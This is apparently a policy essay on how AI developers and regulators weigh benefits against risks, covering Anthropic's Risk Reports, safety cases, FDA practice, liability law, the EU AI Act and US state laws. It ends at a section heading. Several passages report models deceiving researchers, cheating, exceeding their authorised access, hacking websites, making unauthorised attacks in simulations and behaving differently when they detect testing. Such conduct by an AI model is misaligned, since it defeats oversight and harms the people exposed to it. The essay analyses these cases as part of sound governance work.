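- The World Health Organization's Africa office used to need up to a day for each situation report on an Ebola outbreak, and with Claude it needs less than an hour. This is a proper comparison with earlier practice, but it doesn't show whether faster reports led to fewer infections.
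- In Burkina Faso, a team used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. These revealed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating and addressing the difference, and any benefit to the women will depend on what it manages to change.
- Security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious software flaws. As the Glasswing figures showed, finding flaws is much easier than getting them repaired.

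All three are good reasons to look for a benefit. An independent assessor would also ask how often similar projects achieved nothing and what the teams would have done without Claude.

Anthropic has begun to let outsiders check its reasoning about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that one of the February ratings rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had become too good for most of the tests. Anthropic used the survey to argue that its best model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. There is reason to be cautious about the survey, because software developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

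In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the company's report would not have known that experts with access to the private evidence disagreed on this point.

The value of such a review depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. For the later review of automated research, METR saw extensive private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in mid-October,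 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

These reviews cover the sections on risk. Under the policy, reviewers judge the report's information about risks, its reasoning and its redactions, and recommend ways to reduce risk. Their task doesn't specifically include checking the benefits. That would also require different reviewers, because an organisation that knows how to test a model for sabotage may know little about whether faster reports shorten an epidemic.

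### Open reasoning and broken promises

Anthropic's earlier policy depended less on this kind of judgement. It committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic abandoned that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

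*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says it is better for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the new Risk Reports, but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company could always revise its policy, even if many people had the impression that it had bound itself.

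Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic can still change the new policy whenever it likes, so "the central principle is trust". Thezvi also says that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. This is a real harm, because an employee who joined because of the old policy, or a legislator who decided that a law was unnecessary, can't easily reverse that decision.

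GovAI's argument is stronger for some commitments than for others. Keeping absolute risk below a fixed level, as a developer might promise to do, can become extremely burdensome if a reckless rival catches up. The burden of publishing benefit estimates, rejected options and stop conditions stays about the same whatever rivals do, so competition is a much weaker excuse for breaking a promise to publish them.

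Anthropic has kept some firm commitments that apply only in certain circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Large benefits don't create an exception, so the commitment works like a risk limit in that situation.

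Anthropic revised its definition of such a model on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. Under the new definition, the company would not count the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. But a company that redefines a threshold shortly before measuring itself against it should expect some suspicion. Anthropic did publish the change, so readers can still apply the old definition.

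### Models that stay inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of abilities, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

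Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is hard to evaluate without knowing the reason for it. Thezvi suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work, or that it may be too dangerous to release. The public probably loses little if the model is specialised. If it is too dangerous, Anthropic also has to justify using it internally, since it could misbehave inside the company or be stolen. Thezvi points out that Anthropic's security precautions do not cover attacks by nation states.

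A developer gets most of the direct benefit from a model it uses internally. Benzinga reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, and that the company's AI research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. Outsiders benefit only if the extra speed leads to something they need, such as a safer model or a new medicine. If it mainly makes the next generation of AI arrive sooner, it adds to the acceleration that Anthropic can't classify as good or bad. When developers assess internal use, they should therefore explain what they will do with the time it saves.

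Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. A Risk Report must include any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, it must include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Anthropic must also review internal deployments that no earlier report covered and say whether they still seem reasonable. This gives the public some information, but usually after the company has started using the model.

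### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had deceived researchers and, according to Gangwar, had also cheated and accessed applications beyond its authorisation. These reasons all concern the model's conduct rather than its usefulness.

Under the two-step rule, OpenAI would not have needed to estimate the model's benefits if there had been no safe way to release it. Deception is an especially good reason to stop the assessment early, because if a model misleads its testers, they have less reason to believe its other good results, including those that seem to show a benefit.

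The public probably lost fairly little from the cancellation, because GPT-6 Astra was still available. If the older model saved someone ten hours a month and the new one would have saved eleven, that person lost one hour a month. The loss would be much greater for a system with no close substitute. If a hospital's sepsis system deceived its testers, the hospital would be right to keep it away from patients, but scrapping it instead of repairing it could mean hundreds more deaths a year. To explain a cancellation fully, a developer should therefore say whether it considered retraining the model or limiting it to tasks where it could not act without approval.

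### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the pharmacy chain, the main claim might be that its medicines assistant will make serious errors in no more than 0.1% of its answers to customers. Two smaller claims would be that the test questions resemble what customers ask and that the pharmacists who marked the answers could recognise a serious error. If either is false, a good test score doesn't support the main claim.

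*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic wrote a pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report covering nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Working on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Anthropic called the result a risk report because it was not arguing that the model met a level of risk set in advance. A company can truthfully report any level of risk, whereas the author of a safety case has to argue that the risk is acceptable.

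The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August comes close to a safety case in form, with eight numbered claims and evidence under each. It divides the risk according to whether Anthropic already knows about a form of misalignment, and whether the misalignment appears widely or only in particular contexts. In simplified form, the calculation is

risk = sum of (p × h × u)

where p is the chance that a given form of misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an undiscovered form that would do $50 billion of damage, and the safeguards leave a tenth of it unprevented. The expected harm is then $100 million. If the safeguards leave half unprevented, it is $500 million.

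Breaking the risk down this way lets critics say which part they reject. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. This kind of dependence can make a case look stronger than it is. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail once in 1,000 times. If all three also fail whenever the model can act covertly, and there is a 5% chance that it can, the chance that all three fail is at least 5%, or at least 50 times as high.

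The author should also compare the argument with the company's record. Anthropic relies partly on its ability to notice misbehaviour. Thezvi objects that a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a large review of past tests revealed the problem. This doesn't prove that the current monitoring would fail, but a claim that the company would notice misbehaviour needs evidence from tests in which it deliberately creates incidents and counts how often its monitors find them.

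### What a written case for deployment should add

Even a perfect safety case answers only the first of the three questions, whether the system is safe enough. A written case for deployment should start with the safety case and then explain why this option is better than the others. For the flaw-finding tool, the additional part might fit on one page. The figures here come from the earlier worked example, with some further invented details:

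| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Vetted access for one year, with an estimated net benefit of $190m |
| Options rejected | General access: $90m less valuable, and its 1% chance of a severe event exceeds the 0.2% limit. Withholding: $190m less valuable |
| Benefit evidence | Six-month comparison of repaired flaws at 40 organisations with the tool and 40 without; no direct evidence yet on attacks prevented |
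| Who loses | Volunteer maintainers, who will spend about 30,000 hours on false reports; the company will pay for people to check reports first |
| Stop conditions | Suspend all accounts if an attacker uses one in a serious attack; admit no new users if unrepaired reports exceed three months' work |
| Dissent | Two of nine assessors put the yearly chance of a severe event at 0.5%; the others put it at 0.1% |
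| Outside review | Names of the reviewers, what they saw, what they disputed and what the company removed |

The document should list the options the company rejected so that readers can see whether it overlooked any, such as a three-month delay or a version that finds flaws but can't exploit them. It should also give the reason for each rejection, because an option that failed because of a risk limit might become acceptable with better safeguards, while one that failed because nobody wanted the product would not.

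The case for deployment should identify which step in the argument for the benefit has the weakest evidence. Here, the comparison would show whether organisations repaired more flaws, but the company would still be assuming that the repairs prevented attacks. By stating that assumption, the company can see what to study next and avoid treating the number of flaws found as a measure of how many people were protected.

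In the entry on losers, the company should give the size of the loss and say whether it will compensate the maintainers. Writing "some additional burden on the open-source community" would hide the 30,000 hours. If the company decides not to compensate the maintainers, it should explain why it thinks the deployment is still fair to them.

Dissent is easy to leave out because the company has already decided by the time it publishes the case, but in this example it could change the decision. At a 0.5% chance of a severe event, the expected loss is $250 million, and vetted access has a net benefit of −$10 million instead of $190 million. The average of the nine estimates is about 0.19%, just within the limit, which gives a net benefit of roughly $146 million. The option would fail with the safety margin discussed earlier, which required an estimate of 0.1% or less. Readers who saw only the majority's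 figure would not know how close the decision was.

Anthropic has some procedures for recording dissent. Its leaders receive internal criticism of each Risk Report and pass it on to the board and the Trust, at least 200 employees see the unredacted version, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. But the policy does not require the company to publish the criticism. The August report does include Claude's review of the misalignment section. Such a review may catch errors, but it can't replace criticism from a named employee or outsider, because Anthropic trained Claude.

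Reviewers should see the evidence on both benefits and safety before the release, while their objections can still change the decision. Anthropic's policy gives external reviewers 30 days from receiving a report, and requires a full review only when the report covers highly capable models and the company has redacted important information. The Trust can request a full review in other cases, but thezvi notes that it did not do so for the August report. Some details of a dangerous capability have to stay secret, but the company can show them to the reviewers and tell the public that it has removed something.

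The amount of work should depend on the stakes. One page and a comparison of marks would be enough for the revision timetables, and six months of interviews would be far too much. Long documents can also go unread. Thezvi describes the August report as 186 pages, and few of the people it affects will read that much.

Finally, the company should publish a follow-up on a date named in the original case. If it predicted that the tool would lead to 3,000 additional repairs in a year and the actual number was 600, the follow-up should give both figures. Readers would then know how much to trust the company's next prediction, and the company would have to explain why a benefit one-fifth as large still justified the same risk.

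## What regulators can require

A company that judges its own deployments can write a weak case for them or none at all, but a regulator can demand a better one. Legal duties are easiest to sort by what the company must show. A disclosure law requires it to publish what it knows about the risk. An acceptable-risk rule requires it to show that the risk is low enough. A benefit test also requires it to show that the product does enough good to justify the remaining risk. Almost all AI-specific law is about disclosure or acceptable risk, but medicines regulators have applied a benefit test for more than 60 years.

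### How medicines regulators weigh benefit and risk

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show that it was safe. It did not have to show that the drug worked until Congress changed the law in 1962. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviewed the drugs it had allowed on safety alone. By 1984 it had found that 2,225 of 3,443 products were effective and that 1,051, almost a third, did not do what their makers claimed, with the rest undecided. The share of AI products that don't work as claimed could be higher or lower, but nobody will know if regulators look only at safety.

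The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out current practice. A company needs substantial evidence that its drug has the claimed effect. Because every drug can do harm, the FDA considers a drug safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks. So the word "safe" includes a judgment about benefit in drug law, but usually not in an AI company's safety framework.

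FDA reviewers work through four headings. Under each, they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons, and they finish with an overall judgment. They don't calculate a score. The same headings fit the sepsis system well and a general-purpose model badly:

| FDA heading | Sepsis system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | Sepsis, which kills 2,000 of every 10,000 patients in these hospitals | None in particular; people use the model for homework, contracts and code |
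| Current treatments | Doctors' existing care | Different for every use: a tutor, a lawyer, a rival's model |
| Benefit | 340 patients rescued | Large in some uses, zero in others |
| Risk and its management | 40 deaths from bad advice; only doctors who can check the advice may use it | Errors in every use, plus misuse |

Several parts of the FDA's approach would work for AI. Reviewers accept more risk when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when the product is for healthy people. They may also approve a drug that is too dangerous for patients in general if it is limited to a smaller group or a lower dose. Similarly, a company might restrict an AI model to vetted users or remove some of its functions. The case for approval is also stronger if patients can tell early whether a drug is working, because those who get no benefit can stop taking it. This argument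 would be weak for a coding assistant, because its users may misjudge whether it saves them time, as METR's first trial showed.

With opioids and other controlled drugs, the FDA counts harm to people who were never patients, such as someone who takes a relative's pills. An AI regulator would have to do the same for victims of fraud and cyberattacks.

The main obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no label stating what it is for. The FDA approves a drug for a specific condition in a specific group of patients. If a model had 500 important uses and a good trial of each cost $2 million, its developer would have to spend $1 billion, and a newer model would probably be out before the trials ended. The FDA doesn't control every use of a drug either, since doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for conditions that aren't on its label, but almost every use of a general-purpose model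 would be off-label.

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by approving particular uses instead of whole models. The FDA does this for some AI, because software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment can count as a medical device. Most makers of AI devices have shown that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. This is quicker than a full trial, but if the evidence for the older device was poor, the evidence for the new one may be poor too. Approving by use also depends on what the seller says the product is for, so a company whose chatbot answers questions about symptoms may escape review by never describing it as a medical product.

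### The risk-utility test in product liability

Courts also weigh benefits against risks, but only after someone is hurt. In the United States, an injured person can sue a manufacturer over a defective design. Many state courts decide whether a design was defective using the risk-utility test, which compares it with a safer alternative. Roughly, the design is defective if

cost of the safer design + usefulness lost < harm prevented

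The pharmacy chain's medicines assistant, for example, was expected to cause 20 hospital admissions a year. Suppose that checking every answer against a list of known interactions would cost the chain $150,000 a year, cause customers inconvenience worth another $50,000, and prevent 12 of those admissions, saving $480,000 at $40,000 each. A court could well find the assistant defective without the check. Making the assistant refuse every question about interactions would prevent all 20 admissions, saving $800,000, but the test does not require this if the answers are worth $3 million a year to customers.

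In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A company that expects to bear this burden of proof has a good reason to collect evidence of benefit before it sells the product.

Still, courts applying the test usually compare two designs, rather than decide whether the product should be sold at all. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, a few products may be so dangerous and so useless that selling them is unreasonable even if no safer version exists. Its example is an exploding cigar. Courts rarely reach that conclusion. Lawsuits also do little about small losses spread over many people. For example, a pupil who loses ten minutes a day to a useless revision timetable is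 unlikely to sue.

For a long time it was also unclear whether software counted as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. New European Union rules expressly cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but their main test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

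Advertising law deals with benefit more directly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have evidence for factual claims about their products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. This kind of enforcement is cheap and applies to every industry, but a company can avoid it by making vaguer claims.

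### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited, for example, building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

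A seller cannot escape a ban by proving that its product is useful, because legislators already weighed usefulness against harm when they wrote the law. The bans work like the first step of the two-step rule, which discards options that violate people's rights. One exception does require a comparison, and it lets police use live facial recognition in public for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child. They must consider how serious and likely the harm would be if they didn't use it, as well as the consequences for everyone whose face they scan. Not using the technology is a proper baseline, and this comparison is as close as the Act comes to a benefit test.

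The "high-risk" category, one level below the banned systems, includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit and public services. Before using one, public bodies and some private companies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do to them, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. They don't have to show that the system works better than whatever it replaces, so a welfare office could complete the assessment correctly for a system that makes its decisions no faster or fairer.

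The office has time to improve on this, because the Omnibus moved the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. European data protection law already goes a little further by requiring an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data to assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The organisation would struggle to argue that a system with no benefit was necessary.

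### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can meet those extra duties. The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, so a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling models, since 2 August 2026.

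Under the Code, a developer identifies the large-scale risks from its model and estimates each one. It then compares these estimates with risk levels it defined beforehand, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and leaves a safety margin. If it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

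The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable, how it made the decision, and under what foreseeable conditions its justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could become stop conditions. But the developer doesn't have to include evidence of benefit, so a model that was no use to anyone would pass if its risks were low enough.

The Code allows a developer to consider a model's benefits but doesn't require it to prove them. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them, so it could argue that a model with great medical value deserves a higher risk limit. Samwald and colleagues also encourage protections that reduce biological risks without blocking useful biomedical work.

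One explanation is that the rules follow the tradition of safety engineering. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general risk management standards cover opportunities as well as losses, while safety standards cover only harm. Safety engineers have good reason to leave out benefits, since a factory owner shouldn't be able to justify a dangerous machine by its higher output. But engineers normally assess a machine that somebody has already decided to buy for a known purpose. For a new AI capability, that decision may never have been made.

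### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's main duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

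The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any restrictions, and a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires identical frameworks and release reports but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

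These laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without human supervision, or a model that evades control. If a chatbot gave fatal medical advice to 1,000 people one at a time, their deaths would not meet the definition.

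None of the three laws requires evidence of benefit. A developer has to say what its model is for, but not whether the model does it well. California's legislators wrote in their bill's opening findings that AI policy should balance benefits against risks, but the findings impose no duty on developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

New York came closer to a benefit test in its original law, which the governor signed in December 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on the value of the activity that creates it, so a court applying the clause might have had to consider the model's benefits. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments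 in March 2026 removed this prohibition, along with a requirement for annual audits. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar prohibition.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate kept an audit requirement. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any important failure to comply. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the audits check companies against their own standards. The audits therefore make it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but have much less effect on what it promises.

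This has an awkward consequence for benefit assessments. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million when a large developer first breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. If a developer included a benefit assessment in its framework, it might face a penalty for skipping one. The threat would make the promise more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out. (For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's income, so the bad publicity may matter more.)

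New York's new AI office can make further rules, which Cooley notes may include additional reporting requirements. The office could ask developers to publish the benefits they expect and, a year later, what happened. It isn't clear that a law about catastrophic risk gives it that power. Congress could also override the state laws, as the White House has urged.

### The US government as a buyer

The US government has asked its own agencies for evidence of benefit when they use AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must describe the system's purpose and expected benefit, its costs, the quality of its data and its possible effects on people. An official must also accept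 the remaining risk.

The 2024 instructions that these replaced stated the test more plainly. Agencies had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and were not to use it if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

Suppose an agency expects an AI system to cut the average wait for a disability payment from 120 days to 90. If the wait is still 115 days a year later because staff recheck everything the system does, the agency has gained only a sixth of the expected benefit and has a reason to reconsider. Without the 90-day target, it might have accurately reported that the system had made payments faster, without showing how far the improvement fell short.

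An agency can do this because it has one task, one group of claimants and records of how long they used to wait. It also has less reason than a developer to exaggerate the benefit, although the official who chose the system may still want it to look successful. Senior officials can waive some requirements, and national security systems are exempt. Even so, the rules show that a government can demand evidence of benefit without judging the value of every AI model.

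### The power to block training or release

Proposals in 2026 would let governments block a training run or release that they consider too dangerous. Earlier, in September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Without such a law, the US government has had to improvise, for example by using export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5.

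Whether a model is deployed can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law sets a limit of 0.2% on the yearly chance of a severe event, and honest estimates for a new model run from 0.1% to 3%. The model will probably go ahead if the government must prove that it exceeds the limit before blocking it, but will probably have to wait if the developer must prove that it is below the limit. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer should bear the burden, because it has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests.

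Blocking a training run is harder to justify by weighing benefits, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist, and the government would have only forecasts of its benefits and harms. A temporary hold is easier to assess. If the model would bring $2 billion in benefits a year, a three-month hold costs about $500 million. The hold breaks even if the tests and repairs made during it reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. If the government made the hold permanent without new evidence, the cost would keep growing.

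The power to block dangerous models lets a government enforce a risk limit without a benefit test. But the limit gives the government no basis for judging models whose risk falls just below it, so a developer could still expose the public to a 0.19% yearly chance of disaster to offer a slightly better shopping assistant.

### The case against a benefit test

The most common objection to a benefit test is that it delays good products. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Still, officials do have the incentive to delay approval that worried Peltzman, because they may have to answer publicly for approving a harmful product, while nobody can identify the patients who died waiting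 for a good one.

How much the delay matters depends on how many products are bad. Suppose a good sepsis system saves 300 lives a year, and a bad one costs 200 lives a year for three years before anyone notices, or 600 in total. A six-month review that reliably tells them apart costs 150 lives for each good system and saves 600 for each bad one. If q is the share of systems that are bad, the review saves lives overall when

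600q > 150(1 − q)

which means when q is above 20%. If fewer than one system in five is bad, the hospitals would do better to skip the review.

Suppose regulators grant provisional approval, which lets hospitals use the system for half of their patients during the review. For each good system, the delay now leads to only 75 deaths. Each bad system kills 50 people before the review ends, so the review prevents 550 deaths instead of 600. The review is then worth having when q is above 12%. It also becomes more informative, because the other half of the patients can serve as a comparison group.

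Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease with few treatments based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm that patients benefit. An AI regulator could similarly approve a system based on evidence that doctors make better decisions with it, then require evidence of its effect on patients' health.

The confirming trial may never be finished, or nobody may act on its results. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, the results of a large trial indicated that it didn't work, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress authorized the agency to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

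Another objection is that officials can't predict what a new technology will be good for. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, no official could have listed its uses, and a demand for proof of benefit might have kept it off the market. This is a convincing argument against testing general-purpose models as a whole, but a much weaker one against testing a specific claim. The FDA checks whether a drug does what its maker says without having to predict how many people will buy it or judge whether its price is fair.

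Officials might also use the test to suppress products they dislike, such as AI companions or a chatbot whose politics they oppose, by declaring them worthless. The regulator should therefore judge only the outcomes that the company claims, publish its reasons and allow an appeal. For products that mainly provide entertainment or opinion, it should let users judge the benefits and address only the harms.

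Purchasers can take over much of the work of evaluation from regulators. In Britain, one body licenses medicines, and another, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises on whether the health service in England should pay for them, partly by comparing the health gained with the cost. A similar body could test AI systems for schools or hospitals and publish the results, so that each school or hospital wouldn't have to run its own trial. But purchasers have less reason to count harms to outsiders, so their evaluations can't replace a regulator when a product might injure people who didn't buy it.

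The hardest objection to answer is that a benefit test favours large companies. A $5 million trial costs 1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 50% for one that earns $10 million. Governments could exempt small companies, but bad advice from a small company can harm a patient just as much. It would be fairer for governments to fund some trials and let companies share evidence when their products use the same model in the same way. Large companies would probably keep some advantage, and governments should accept that only where mistakes could do serious harm.

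### Matching duties to stakes

A government could therefore require little of most AI products and much more of a few:

| What could go wrong | Example | What the company must show | Who judges the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses that people can recover from | Revision timetables | Evidence for whatever it advertises | The buyer |
| Unfair decisions about jobs, credit or public services | A system that ranks job applicants | A published comparison with current practice, including error rates for different groups | The purchaser; a regulator can inspect the evidence |
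| Death or serious injury, one person at a time | The sepsis system | Better decisions by doctors before approval; better survival within two years | A regulator, first provisionally and then finally |
| A disaster that affects thousands | General access to the flaw-finding tool | A risk below a fixed limit, then a written case comparing the release options | A regulator with the power to block release, advised by outside experts |

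The duties depend on both the model and how people use it. A developer would have to show once that its general-purpose model stayed below the limit for disasters. A company that turned the model into a sepsis system would then need approval for that use, while one that turned it into a homework planner would only have to advertise it honestly. If the planner later began recommending medicines to pupils, its maker would need approval too.

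Provisional approval should end automatically if the evidence doesn't arrive on time. The sepsis system's maker would then have to persuade the regulator to keep it in use, and the regulator wouldn't have to spend years trying to get it off the market, as the FDA had to with Makena.

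## How affected people and the public can take part

A regulator can make a developer give its reasons, but someone still has to decide whether the benefits are worth the risks. That decision depends partly on values, and people who build AI models have no special authority on those. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, said in 2025 that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit should come from "inclusive public discourse" and democratic decision-making, but so far its members mostly decide for themselves.

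### Who may accept a risk for others

A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation accepts a risk and might also gain from it. By deploying the flaw-finding tool, a company would be accepting a risk on behalf of hospital patients who may gain nothing.

Requiring consent from everyone at risk would be impractical. Suppose a product puts 100,000 people at slight risk, and each of them is 99.99% likely to accept it. The chance that all of them accept is about one in 22,000. Such a rule would forbid driving and nearly all products.

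The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less demanding test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from traffic but benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The sepsis system would probably pass this test, because it endangers the same kind of patients it saves. A voice-cloning tool might fail it, because many victims of fraud get nothing from the tool. The company that profits from the risk-taking is poorly placed to judge whether it is fair, so people who bear the risk should have a say in the decision, even if none of them has a veto.

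Affected people won't always ask for more caution. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists demanded earlier access to unproven drugs, and regulators changed their rules. In 2015, the FDA approved an obesity implant that had missed its main weight-loss target in a clinical trial. Only patients could say what the weight loss was worth to them, and the FDA based its decision partly on a survey showing that some would accept the implant's risks for the weight they could expect to lose.

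### Should the company decide alone?

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour, but argues that no private company should be making that decision. Jackson's reasons are that companies earn more by having the best model on the market, and that a competitor may release a dangerous model even if OpenAI does not. Jackson also doubts OpenAI's openness, because the company apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

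Test results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra support the case for outside scrutiny, because without an outside test the public would have had only OpenAI's reassuring result. In OpenAI's own test, the model never attacked the decoys. But Jackson reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found it making unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The two results could both be right, since the tests used different situations and the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

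Developers know their models best, but they may know little about a hospital's night shift, and technical knowledge can't settle how many wrong diagnoses are acceptable in return for a faster service. A developer could explain the evidence and a public body could decide, much as expert witnesses and a jury do in a trial, provided the developer hands over the evidence.

Another objection is that democratic bodies are slow. In Snohomish County, Washington, a citizens' assembly made its recommendations almost a year after news reports about local officials' use of AI. A developer may release several models in that time. But the public can still decide general questions in advance, such as the highest acceptable yearly chance of a severe event, and officials can then apply the answers to each model.

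A reader of Jackson's article replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. This is a good argument for letting a company withhold a model without permission, but releasing one exposes other people to its risks, so a release could require approval from both the company and a public body. Suppose each would approve 20% of harmful models and reject 10% of worthwhile ones. If their errors were independent, only 4% of the harmful models would get through, but 19% of the worthwhile ones would be lost. In practice, a public body that relied on the company's evidence would repeat many of its mistakes, so more harmful models would get through.

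### Why refusing a product is not enough

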